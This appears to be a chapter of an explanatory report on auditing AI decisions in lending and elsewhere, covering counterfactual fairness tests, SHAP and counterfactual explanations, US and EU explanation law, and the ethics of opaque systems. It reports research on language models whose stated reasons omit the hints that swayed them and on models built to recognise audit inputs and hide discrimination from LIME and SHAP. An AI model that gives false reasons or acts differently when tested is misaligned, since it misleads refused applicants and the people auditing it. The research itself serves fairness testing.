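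*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two replies from other scholars. One is to change only the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, and the other is to treat race as a cluster of features and change them individually. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether an effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination. Morla and colleagues point out that names also suggest social class, so a flipped decision shows that the name mattered but not why. This matters less to the lender than to a philosopher, because the lender has no good reason to refuse a loan over a working-class name either.

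US courts have used much the same test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the court said that the central question in an employment discrimination case was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. So a lender has reason to take a bad result seriously, even if Kohler-Hausmann is right that it doesn't settle the moral question.

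A good result deserves more suspicion, because other facts can stand in for the one that changed. If the lender's scoring model never receives the applicant's name, changing the name will never flip a decision, however unequal the decisions are. The model could still score people by postcode, which in many cities is closely related to ethnicity. Even when Chen and Xiao removed names and kept the listed languages identical, models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of activities and interests. This didn't lead to a detectable difference in hiring scores, so a model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily act on it. The lender can test postcodes separately, and should also compare approval rates between groups where it has the data.

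Altered cases can also be unrealistic. If the tester raises an applicant's income but leaves the ratio of debt to income unchanged, the application contradicts itself, and the tester may learn little about how the model treats real applicants. The tester should update any figure that depends on the changed fact. Other combinations are possible but rare, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of work experience abroad listed on a family business's payroll. Someone who knows the lender's customers should read a sample of the altered applications and discard the strange ones.

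Finally, testers can detect only the effects of facts they think to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by having a language model read sample applications and suggest facts to change. Software then created the pairs and applied McNemar's test. This method found effects of race and gender, as well as others that few testers would have looked for. One model was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and two others approved more loans when the application had a formal tone.

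When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain facts, their software detected 85% of these planted preferences. But the software can test only facts that a language model suggests, and its altered cases need checking. A filter removed 42% of the suggested facts because the paired versions also differed in other ways. Testing many facts also produces false alarms. A lender that tested 20 irrelevant facts, each with a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, would expect one false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of facts tested.

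### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). By their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, allowing for everything else about the person that would then have been different. For a person in group *a* with other facts *x*, this means that for every other group *a′* and every possible prediction *y*:

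P(Ŷ(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ(*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

Here Ŷ(*a′*) is the prediction the system would have made if the person had belonged to group *a′*. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains that this counterfactual holds fixed only the facts that group membership does not influence, whereas swapping the name on a form leaves every other fact on it unchanged.

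Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $38,000, and refuses an applicant from group B who earns $37,000. Changing the applicant's name makes no difference. But suppose the lender also believes that discrimination by employers lowers the pay of people in group B by $3,000. It would calculate the counterfactual in three steps:

1. Work out what the applicant's background would have earned without the penalty: $37,000 + $3,000 = $40,000.
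2. Change the applicant's group to A, which carries no penalty.
3. Apply the lending rule to the new income of $40,000, which leads to an approval.

The decision changes, so the refusal was counterfactually unfair. But if the true penalty were $500, the counterfactual income would be $37,500. The lender would still refuse the loan, so the refusal would count as fair.

The answer therefore depends on a causal model that the lender has to supply. The lender must specify which facts influence which others and by how much, and assume that no important influence is missing. Data alone often can't show which model is right, because different models can fit the same records. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart object that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their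 closeness to the real one. Two lenders could make different choices in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same refusal.

Another critique, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), argues that the definition comes close to requiring equal approval rates for each group. If so, a lender could learn much of what it needs by comparing those rates, without having to defend a causal model.

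## Can an opaque system's decisions be made understandable?

A business that wants to explain its AI system's decisions has three options. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow each step from input to output. It can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. If the system is a language model, the business can also prompt it to explain its decisions. Only an interpretable model guarantees that the explanation matches what the system did. The law often accepts explanations without that guarantee, but explanations of any kind have helped people notice a system's mistakes less than hoped.

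### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose an applicant has $12,000 of debt and missed two payments in the past year. She scores 540, and the lender's cut-off is 600.

If the lender uses a scorecard, a common kind of interpretable model, it can show her the whole calculation. This one starts everyone at 700 points, then takes off 40 for each missed payment in the past year and 20 for each $3,000 of debt:

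700 − (2 × 40) − (4 × 20) = 540

The applicant can check the sum and see whether the lender has wrongly recorded a payment as missed. She can also work out that she would have passed with no missed payments, or with $3,000 of debt.

Now suppose the score came from an opaque model. The lender could use SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, to calculate how many points each fact in the application added to or subtracted from the average score, here 640. SHAP measures how the score changes as each of the applicant's facts replaces the corresponding fact from other applicants.

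| Facts taken from her application | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 640 |
| Missed payments only | 590 |
| Debt only | 620 |
| Both | 540 |

Her missed payments lower the score by 50 points if the software adds them first, and by 80 if it adds them after her debt. SHAP uses the average, 65. Her debt lowers the score by 20 points if the software adds it first and by 50 if it adds it second, for an average of 35. Together, 65 and 35 make up the 100-point difference between her score and the average score.

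For a model with *n* facts, the figure for fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *S* is a set of facts that does not include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when only those facts are taken from the application. The sum covers every such set, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*. With 20 facts there are about a million sets, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample. Decision trees have a faster exact method, but it requires the model file. A lender without the file would have to submit many altered applications or get the figures from its provider.

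The lender could instead give her a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these in 2017 as a way to tell people what would have changed a decision without revealing how the model works. Their method searches for an altered application *x′* that is close to the real one, *x*, but reaches a target score *y′*. It does so by making this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

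The first part measures how far the model's score, *f*(*x′*), is from the target, and the second measures how much the application has changed. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target. The search might find that the model would have approved the applicant if she had missed no payments, or if her debt had been $4,000. Both statements would be true, and the lender would have to choose which one to tell her.

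Finally, the lender could have a language model read the application, make the decision and give its reasons. The model might reply that two recent missed payments and $12,000 of debt make repayment unlikely. This explanation is the easiest to read, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing ensures that it gives the real cause of the refusal. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, two models approved applications more often when they were written in a formal tone. Such a model could refuse this applicant because of her chatty covering note and give her debt as the reason. Asking a language model to explain another model's score is even less reliable, because the language model has no access to the calculation behind the score.

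### What US law requires

US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender has 30 days to notify an applicant after receiving a complete application. The reasons it gives must be the main ones, and must accurately describe factors that its system scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a main factor, the lender has to say so, even if the connection with repayment looks odd.

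The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The CFPB also considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. A refused applicant might therefore receive a letter that lists "missed payments" and "amount of debt" but gives no numbers.

The commentary gives lenders some choice over how to select the reasons. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. The results can differ. On the scorecard, the applicant lost 80 points for missed payments and 80 for debt. Suppose people who barely passed lost an average of 20 points for missed payments and 70 for debt. Compared with them, she did worst on missed payments, where she lost 60 more points than average,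 against 10 more for debt. But if all applicants lost an average of 30 and 20, she did worst on debt, where she lost 60 more points than average, against 50 more for missed payments. Her letter would list both factors either way, but with 20 factors and room for four, the choice of comparison could determine which ones an applicant hears about.

Both comparisons assume that every factor has its own points, which isn't true of an opaque model. A lender could use SHAP figures instead, since the commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results. But the commentary doesn't mention SHAP, so the lender would need to be ready to defend that choice. If an application scores near the cut-off and a loan officer reviews and refuses it, the reasons given must come from both the score and the officer's review.

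The CFPB used to be more explicit about AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders could not rely on the reasons printed on its sample forms if those were not the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

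The statute and the regulation still require lenders to give their actual reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB amended the regulation with effect from July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns those reasons. A lender that cites an applicant's income when its model's refusal was based on another factor breaks that rule.

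How strictly regulators will enforce it is unclear. The advocacy group Better Markets complains that the OCC's November framework for bank examiners ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

An accurate reason can also hide a problem. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A denial letter that gives "rental history" as a reason could satisfy the rule without revealing that this factor mainly excludes one ethnic group.

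Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Banks must then tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

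### What EU law requires

In the leading EU case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified only as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

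In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a business must explain to a person the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The business must explain the system even if it is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK, the person in this case, how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the formula, CK's value on each factor, and a list of a year's scores produced by the same rule.

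The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A business that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make excluding access the general rule. A lender that bought its model therefore needs a contract that requires the provider to supply the necessary information, even if the provider would prefer to keep it secret.

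These rights cover significant decisions made solely by automated means. A lender may not be able to avoid them by having a loan officer sign the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers significant decisions based on most types of stand-alone high-risk system, including credit scoring, if the person affected considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right extends to decisions that people make with AI's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes a real decision with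 a score as one input.

The Act is unclear about when this right begins. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that legislators did not postpone Article 86. Read literally, the Act has granted the right since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027, and a court might decide that the right cannot operate without them.

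| Law | Decisions covered | What the business must explain |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Credit refusals, with or without AI | The main factors, but not how or why they counted |
| Colorado's law, from January 2027 | Decisions affecting customers, including loans and accounts | That it used AI, and the data behind a refusal |
| EU data protection law | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Which personal data the system used, and how |
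| Article 86 of the AI Act | Significant decisions based on most stand-alone high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

One explanation may not satisfy all of these laws. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, fits the EU ruling well but may leave out the main reason for a refusal. A model might mark an applicant down mostly for a past bankruptcy yet approve her if she earned $2,000 more. An American lender that mentioned only her income would leave out the factor it was required to disclose.

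### Are post-hoc explanations accurate?

The explanation of a scorecard's decision is the calculation itself, so the two can't differ. Post-hoc explanations of an opaque model may not match what the model does. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that they must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. Her argument applies most clearly to methods that replace the model with a simpler approximation. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to an application that would have changed the decision, can be exactly right about one applicant, since the lender can submit the altered application and check the result.

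Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered such disagreements. In the researchers' own tests, popular methods also frequently differed on which facts mattered most. The data scientists had no agreed way to resolve these differences, and many relied on rules of thumb or on the method they liked best.

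These disagreements do not prove that any method is faulty, because one may measure what moved a score away from the average while another measures how the score responds to a small change. But a lender must give particular reasons in its letter, and choosing the method after seeing the results lets it select the least embarrassing ones. It should choose one method beforehand and use it for every applicant.

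A dishonest provider could also manipulate the explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race or sex and hid this from SHAP and a similar method called LIME. Both methods test a model with altered cases, many of which look unlike real ones, so the researchers added software that recognised the artificial cases. The system discriminated in real cases but decided the artificial ones using a harmless fact, which the explanations then often named as the most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A lender can reduce this risk by running its own counterfactual tests with realistic applications, which the hidden software would be more likely to treat as real.

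Even an accurate counterfactual explanation can go out of date. Suppose the applicant learns that she would have qualified with $4,000 of debt, spends a year paying off the other $8,000, and applies again. If the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the lender may still refuse her. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour the explanation for a fixed period, as long as her other circumstances have not worsened.

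### Do language models give their real reasons?

Researchers usually test a language model's stated reasons by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for instance, used the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option, it probably did so because of the hint, and a complete explanation would mention the hint.

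Reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer, often don't mention the hints they used. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Later research found that a model's working often mentions influences that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read only the working. A lender should therefore keep the working where the provider makes it available, although some providers show only a summary. The study identified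 mentions by keyword, so some may not have acknowledged that the hint affected the answer.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers grade the responses. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods to judge whether models acknowledged the hints they were given, and got overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points. Models from every developer in the study acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that invited them to break rules. This suggests that a lender should be especially suspicious of a model's reasons if the file contains a comment such as "the branch manager expects a refusal".

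*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to treating every omission as a false explanation, because a model's written steps can be part of how it reached its answer even if they never mention the hint. It adds that a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. The experiments used only small and medium-sized models, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The objection is reasonable but does not help a lender much. If the tone of the applicant's writing changed the decision, a letter that mentions only her debt omits something she would need to know to challenge it.

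None of these experiments involved real lending decisions. The closest evidence from business use is Karvonen and Marks's résumé study, in which race and sex influenced the model's decisions but this never appeared in the model's reasoning. A lender can use a model's stated reasons to choose which facts to vary in counterfactual tests, but should not copy those reasons straight into a refusal letter.

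### Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even a fully accurate explanation may not help its reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its estimates. People who saw the workings of a simple model that used two facts about each apartment were better at predicting its estimates, but not significantly better at following them when that would have helped.

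Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people studying the calculation may not have noticed how strange the apartment was. This suggests that a warning about unusual facts could help a loan officer more than a full breakdown of the score.

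Explanations of a biased model did little to improve clinicians' diagnoses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. These were images highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

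The researchers had also made some models systematically wrong, for example by having one diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations sometimes highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but most clinicians followed the model anyway. The 2.3-point difference could have been due to chance. The margin of error includes a benefit of up to about 7 points, so the trial does not show that explanations were useless. Even a benefit that large would not have fully offset the loss in accuracy.

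Experiments on other tasks help explain these results. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

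The form of an explanation seems to affect how well people decide. Lumbroso reports a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which lists of feature scores led people to accept wrong recommendations, but similar examples improved their decisions. A loan officer might learn more from five similar past applicants, and whether they repaid, than from a chart of SHAP figures. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had sources to check or could notice an inconsistency. The insurer's assistant should therefore quote the clause that covers burst pipes, so that the customer can read it.

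Most of this research concerns people deciding whether to accept a system's advice. A refused loan applicant instead needs to check the facts behind the decision, and even a brief explanation may let her do so. If the reason given is "missed payments", she knows whether she missed any, while the loan officer may not. That reason explains little about how the model works, but it could be enough for her to discover that the lender has confused her with somebody else.

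### When an interpretable model is good enough

Rudin's solution is to avoid opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (2019), she argues that businesses often give up interpretability without gaining accuracy. Her claim concerns tabular data, which consists of rows and columns of meaningful facts such as income and age. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be simple.

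Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, the secret model that scores criminal defendants. The rival predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information. COMPAS is not especially accurate, however, so it is rather easy to match. Transparent rules can also be objectionable. These count being a young man against a defendant, but anyone can see that they do and argue about it.

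In a test closer to the lender's case, the credit-scoring company FICO released records of home-equity loans in 2018 and invited researchers to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque models the team had tried. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of interpretable model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

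Interpretable models can also reveal misleading patterns in the data that accuracy tests miss. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model of pneumonia patients that rated those with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers could see the asthma rule and remove it. If the model had been opaque, someone would have had to think of testing for asthma to find the fault.

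An interpretable model that matches an opaque one on average may still be less accurate for a particular lender. If switching to a scorecard raised the error rate from 2% to 2.5%, a lender that decides 10,000 applications a month would make 50 more wrong decisions in that time. The lender can measure the difference by running both models on its own past applications, and may decide that a small loss of accuracy is worthwhile if staff can find and correct faults more easily. It should also check that staff can follow the scorecard, because one with 200 factors is little easier to read than several hundred decision trees.

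Rudin's argument is much weaker for images and language. Unlike an applicant's income, the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself. Her group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from their training data, so a person can judge whether they look alike. These models sort pictures into categories, which is much simpler than answering an insurer's customers. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can converse or operate software as well as current language models do, so the manufacturer cannot simply replace its payment agent with one.

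The manufacturer can still make part of the process interpretable. It could have the language model read each invoice and copy out the supplier, order number and amount. Ordinary software would then apply a fixed rule, such as paying only if the supplier and order number match an order and the amount is within 1% of it. The model might misread an invoice for reasons nobody can trace, but a clerk could compare the copied details with the original and follow every later step to the payment.

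## Is it acceptable to use a system that nobody can explain?

Even a lender that gives every applicant the reasons the law requires must decide whether it is right to refuse people loans using a model that nobody can understand. Some philosophers think a well-tested system needs no explanation, while others think institutions owe people reasons for decisions that shape their lives. A third group objects that critics demand more of machines than of people. The answer depends largely on what happens to people when the system gets their cases wrong, and for some uses the right choice is not to use such a system.

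### Accuracy without explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems by comparing them to medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and testing justified both treatments without a theory of how they worked.

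London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. He calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" and argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, choosing a simpler model over a more accurate one leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

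His defense of accurate systems covers fields like medicine but not structural engineering, where an expert can explain why a bridge will stand. He would also restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This restriction is his answer to the case of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The model was right about who would die under normal hospital care, but nobody had shown that it could tell who would be safe without that care. Somebody still has to notice that these are different tasks, and an opaque model makes that harder.

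The main objection to London's view is that a person cannot tell from a tested average benefit whether the system handled her own case wrongly. Suppose the lender's model refuses 3,000 applicants in a month, and 120 of those refusals are wrong. A refused applicant can learn that 4% of refusals are mistakes, but not whether hers is one of them. Someone taking lithium is better placed, because she and her doctor can see whether her mood has steadied and change the treatment if it hasn't. The applicant never sees what would have happened if she had got the loan. London could reply that an explanation might not reveal the mistake either. The applicant needs some way to find it, and a fresh review of her application might do that just as well.

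Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, objects that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. This is a good reason not to buy a model on its accuracy score alone. The objection is weaker against London, who wants trials that compare a system with normal care and measure patient outcomes. Buijsman accepts that the objection from outcomes no longer applies if an opaque system still produces better results in practice.

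### Reasons owed to the people affected

Washington, D.C., used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. One maths teacher asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The right to explanation* (2022) that the city could not justify this, because people have a right to explanations from institutions that they cannot realistically avoid and that have power over important parts of their lives.

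She bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with an institution. People need to know the rules to plan, to contest errors and to have a say in what the rules should be. For example, an applicant who knows that a lender counts missed payments can set up automatic payments a year before applying. Planning and contesting depend on each other, since it makes little sense to spend a year qualifying for a loan if nobody will correct a mistake at the end.

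Vredenburgh argues that evidence of a problem is often not enough for people to recognize it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known they had anything to complain about.

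She thinks institutions owe people an outline of the rules and the reasons for them, and free access to experts who can help them use it, but not an explanation of every step of a calculation. Her example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have received A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing how the algorithm had processed their own files.

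That case supports Vredenburgh's view that an outline can be enough, but the algorithm did little more than divide one number by another. An outline of a model with hundreds of decision trees might leave out whatever went wrong. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are too complex to summarise accurately. She would rule out an opaque system that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules when the stakes are high and a decision harms them or withholds something they are entitled to.

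Critics reply that institutions can correct mistakes without explaining the system. The lender could offer every refused applicant a new decision by a loan officer who has not seen the score. If a tenth of the 3,000 accepted the offer and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a month. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch a wrong decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because nobody would detect these errors without an explanation.

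A new decision also provides only part of what Vredenburgh wants. An applicant who is rejected again still doesn't know what to change before next year. Buijsman points out that a person may agree with all the facts in her file but want to object to the reasoning, which she can't do without knowing what it was.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that insisting on reasons that are both true and open to checking makes decisions less accurate in fields where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. An experienced investor in start-ups, for instance, might choose worse if she could act only on reasons that others could verify. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a detailed one. Their argument is weaker for consumer lending, because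 interpretable models there are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones.

Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023) that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes breaches it. On this view, a lender that cannot tell whether its model properly accounted for an applicant's circumstances might wrong her even if a careful loan officer would also have refused the loan. Having a loan officer review the decision would partly meet that duty.

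### Are people any easier to explain?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics of opaque AI overestimate how well people can explain themselves. A loan officer may sincerely say that he turned down an applicant because of the applicant's debts, when the real reason was the applicant's scruffy appearance. They also cite research that found even judges to be about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial publicity. People's stated reasons are useful, but they do not reveal the process that produced the decision.

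Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of a machine's decisions should have to include the kind of reasons people give for theirs, such as the main factors and how much each one counted. They support a right to such explanations, and object only to requiring an account of a system's inner workings when nobody requires the same of a loan officer. They would base the level of scrutiny on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Medical screening and parole would need regular checks of actual performance, while a certificate obtained before purchase might be enough for software that recommends films.

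One reply is that a single system repeats the same error at scale. If a lender has ten loan officers, an applicant whom one of them dislikes might do better with another. A model applies the same fault to every application, and if rival lenders buy the same model, the applicant will meet that fault there too. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also affect millions, as a supreme court's do, and that higher stakes call for more transparency whether a person or a system decides. This largely accepts the objection in practice, because by their rule a lender that replaces ten officers with one model should examine the model more closely than it examined any of the officers. Testing and correcting the model may also be easier, since the lender can run thousands of test cases through it and fix a fault for everyone at once.

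Another reply is that nobody can question a machine or hold it responsible as they can a person. Zerilli and colleagues say that the threat of dismissal or disgrace exists to correct bad human motives, which machines don't have. But punishment is only part of responsibility. An applicant can ask a loan officer whether he noticed that she had repaid a debt, and he can admit that he missed it. A language model will also produce an answer, but that answer may be unrelated to why the loan was refused. The applicant therefore needs someone at the lender who will take responsibility for the model. That person may be unable to explain a particular score, but should be able to say why the lender chose the model, how the lender tested it, and what the lender does about known errors.

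Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people's hidden reasoning is at least familiar. It is fairly stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody thinks to look for. The model that preferred Spanish-speaking candidates for a job that didn't require Spanish is a mild example. But researchers found that preference by testing, so Hill's argument supports wider testing at least as strongly as it supports explanation.

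### A film, a loan and a cancer scan

These arguments carry different weight in different cases.

| | Film recommendation | Refused loan | Cancer scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | A dull evening | Access to credit | A missed cancer or a needless biopsy |
| **Chance of appeal** | The viewer picks another film | Only if the lender offers a review | A second reading or more tests |
| **Alternatives** | Reviews, friends, browsing | A scorecard or a loan officer | Radiologists working alone |
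| **Who bears the errors** | The viewer | Wrongly refused applicants; the lender, for bad loans | The patient |
| **Is an opaque system acceptable?** | Yes | Rarely, if it refuses people without review | Yes, as an aid, if trials show that patients do better |

It is acceptable to recommend films with a system that nobody can explain, because the viewer notices a bad recommendation within minutes and loses almost nothing. It might not be acceptable if the same software chose videos for small children, who can't judge what is bad for them.

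Opacity is much harder to defend in the loan case, mainly because the lender has an alternative. A scorecard that made 50 more wrong decisions a month could still leave fewer errors if applicants could check its reasons and so get more than 50 additional wrongful refusals corrected. Opacity would be easier to defend if no scorecard were nearly as accurate and an officer reviewed every refusal. As Vredenburgh points out, it would also matter less if lenders used a variety of models, because one model's quirks would then not shut an applicant out of credit altogether.

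For the scan, suppose that 60 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer. Radiologists find 45 of the cancers alone and 51 with an opaque system. Refusing to use the system would delay the diagnosis of six women. Vredenburgh's point about planning hardly applies, since nobody can get a clear scan by learning the system's rules. If the system helps find a suspicious area, a biopsy can usually show whether it is cancer, and the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy without knowing why the system marked the area.

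A missed cancer gets no such check, so the answer changes if the hospital lets the system clear scans that no radiologist reads, unless a trial has tested that arrangement too. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, argues that the case against autonomous black boxes in medicine is compelling, but that the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation is not.

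### Deciding not to use a system

Most deployment checklists focus more on how to use a system safely than on whether to use it at all. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, sets duties for businesses that already have a high-risk system. NIST's framework is an exception because it includes deciding whether to go ahead with deployment. A business that works through a list of safeguards can easily keep adding reviews and limits to a system it would have been better off not buying.

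In 2018, a committee of the UK's House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying deployment. Zerilli and colleagues object that such rules could keep AI out of the fields that have the most to gain from it. The cancer scan suggests they are right, since the committee's rule would exclude a system that helps to find six more cancers as well as one that refuses loans for no known reason.

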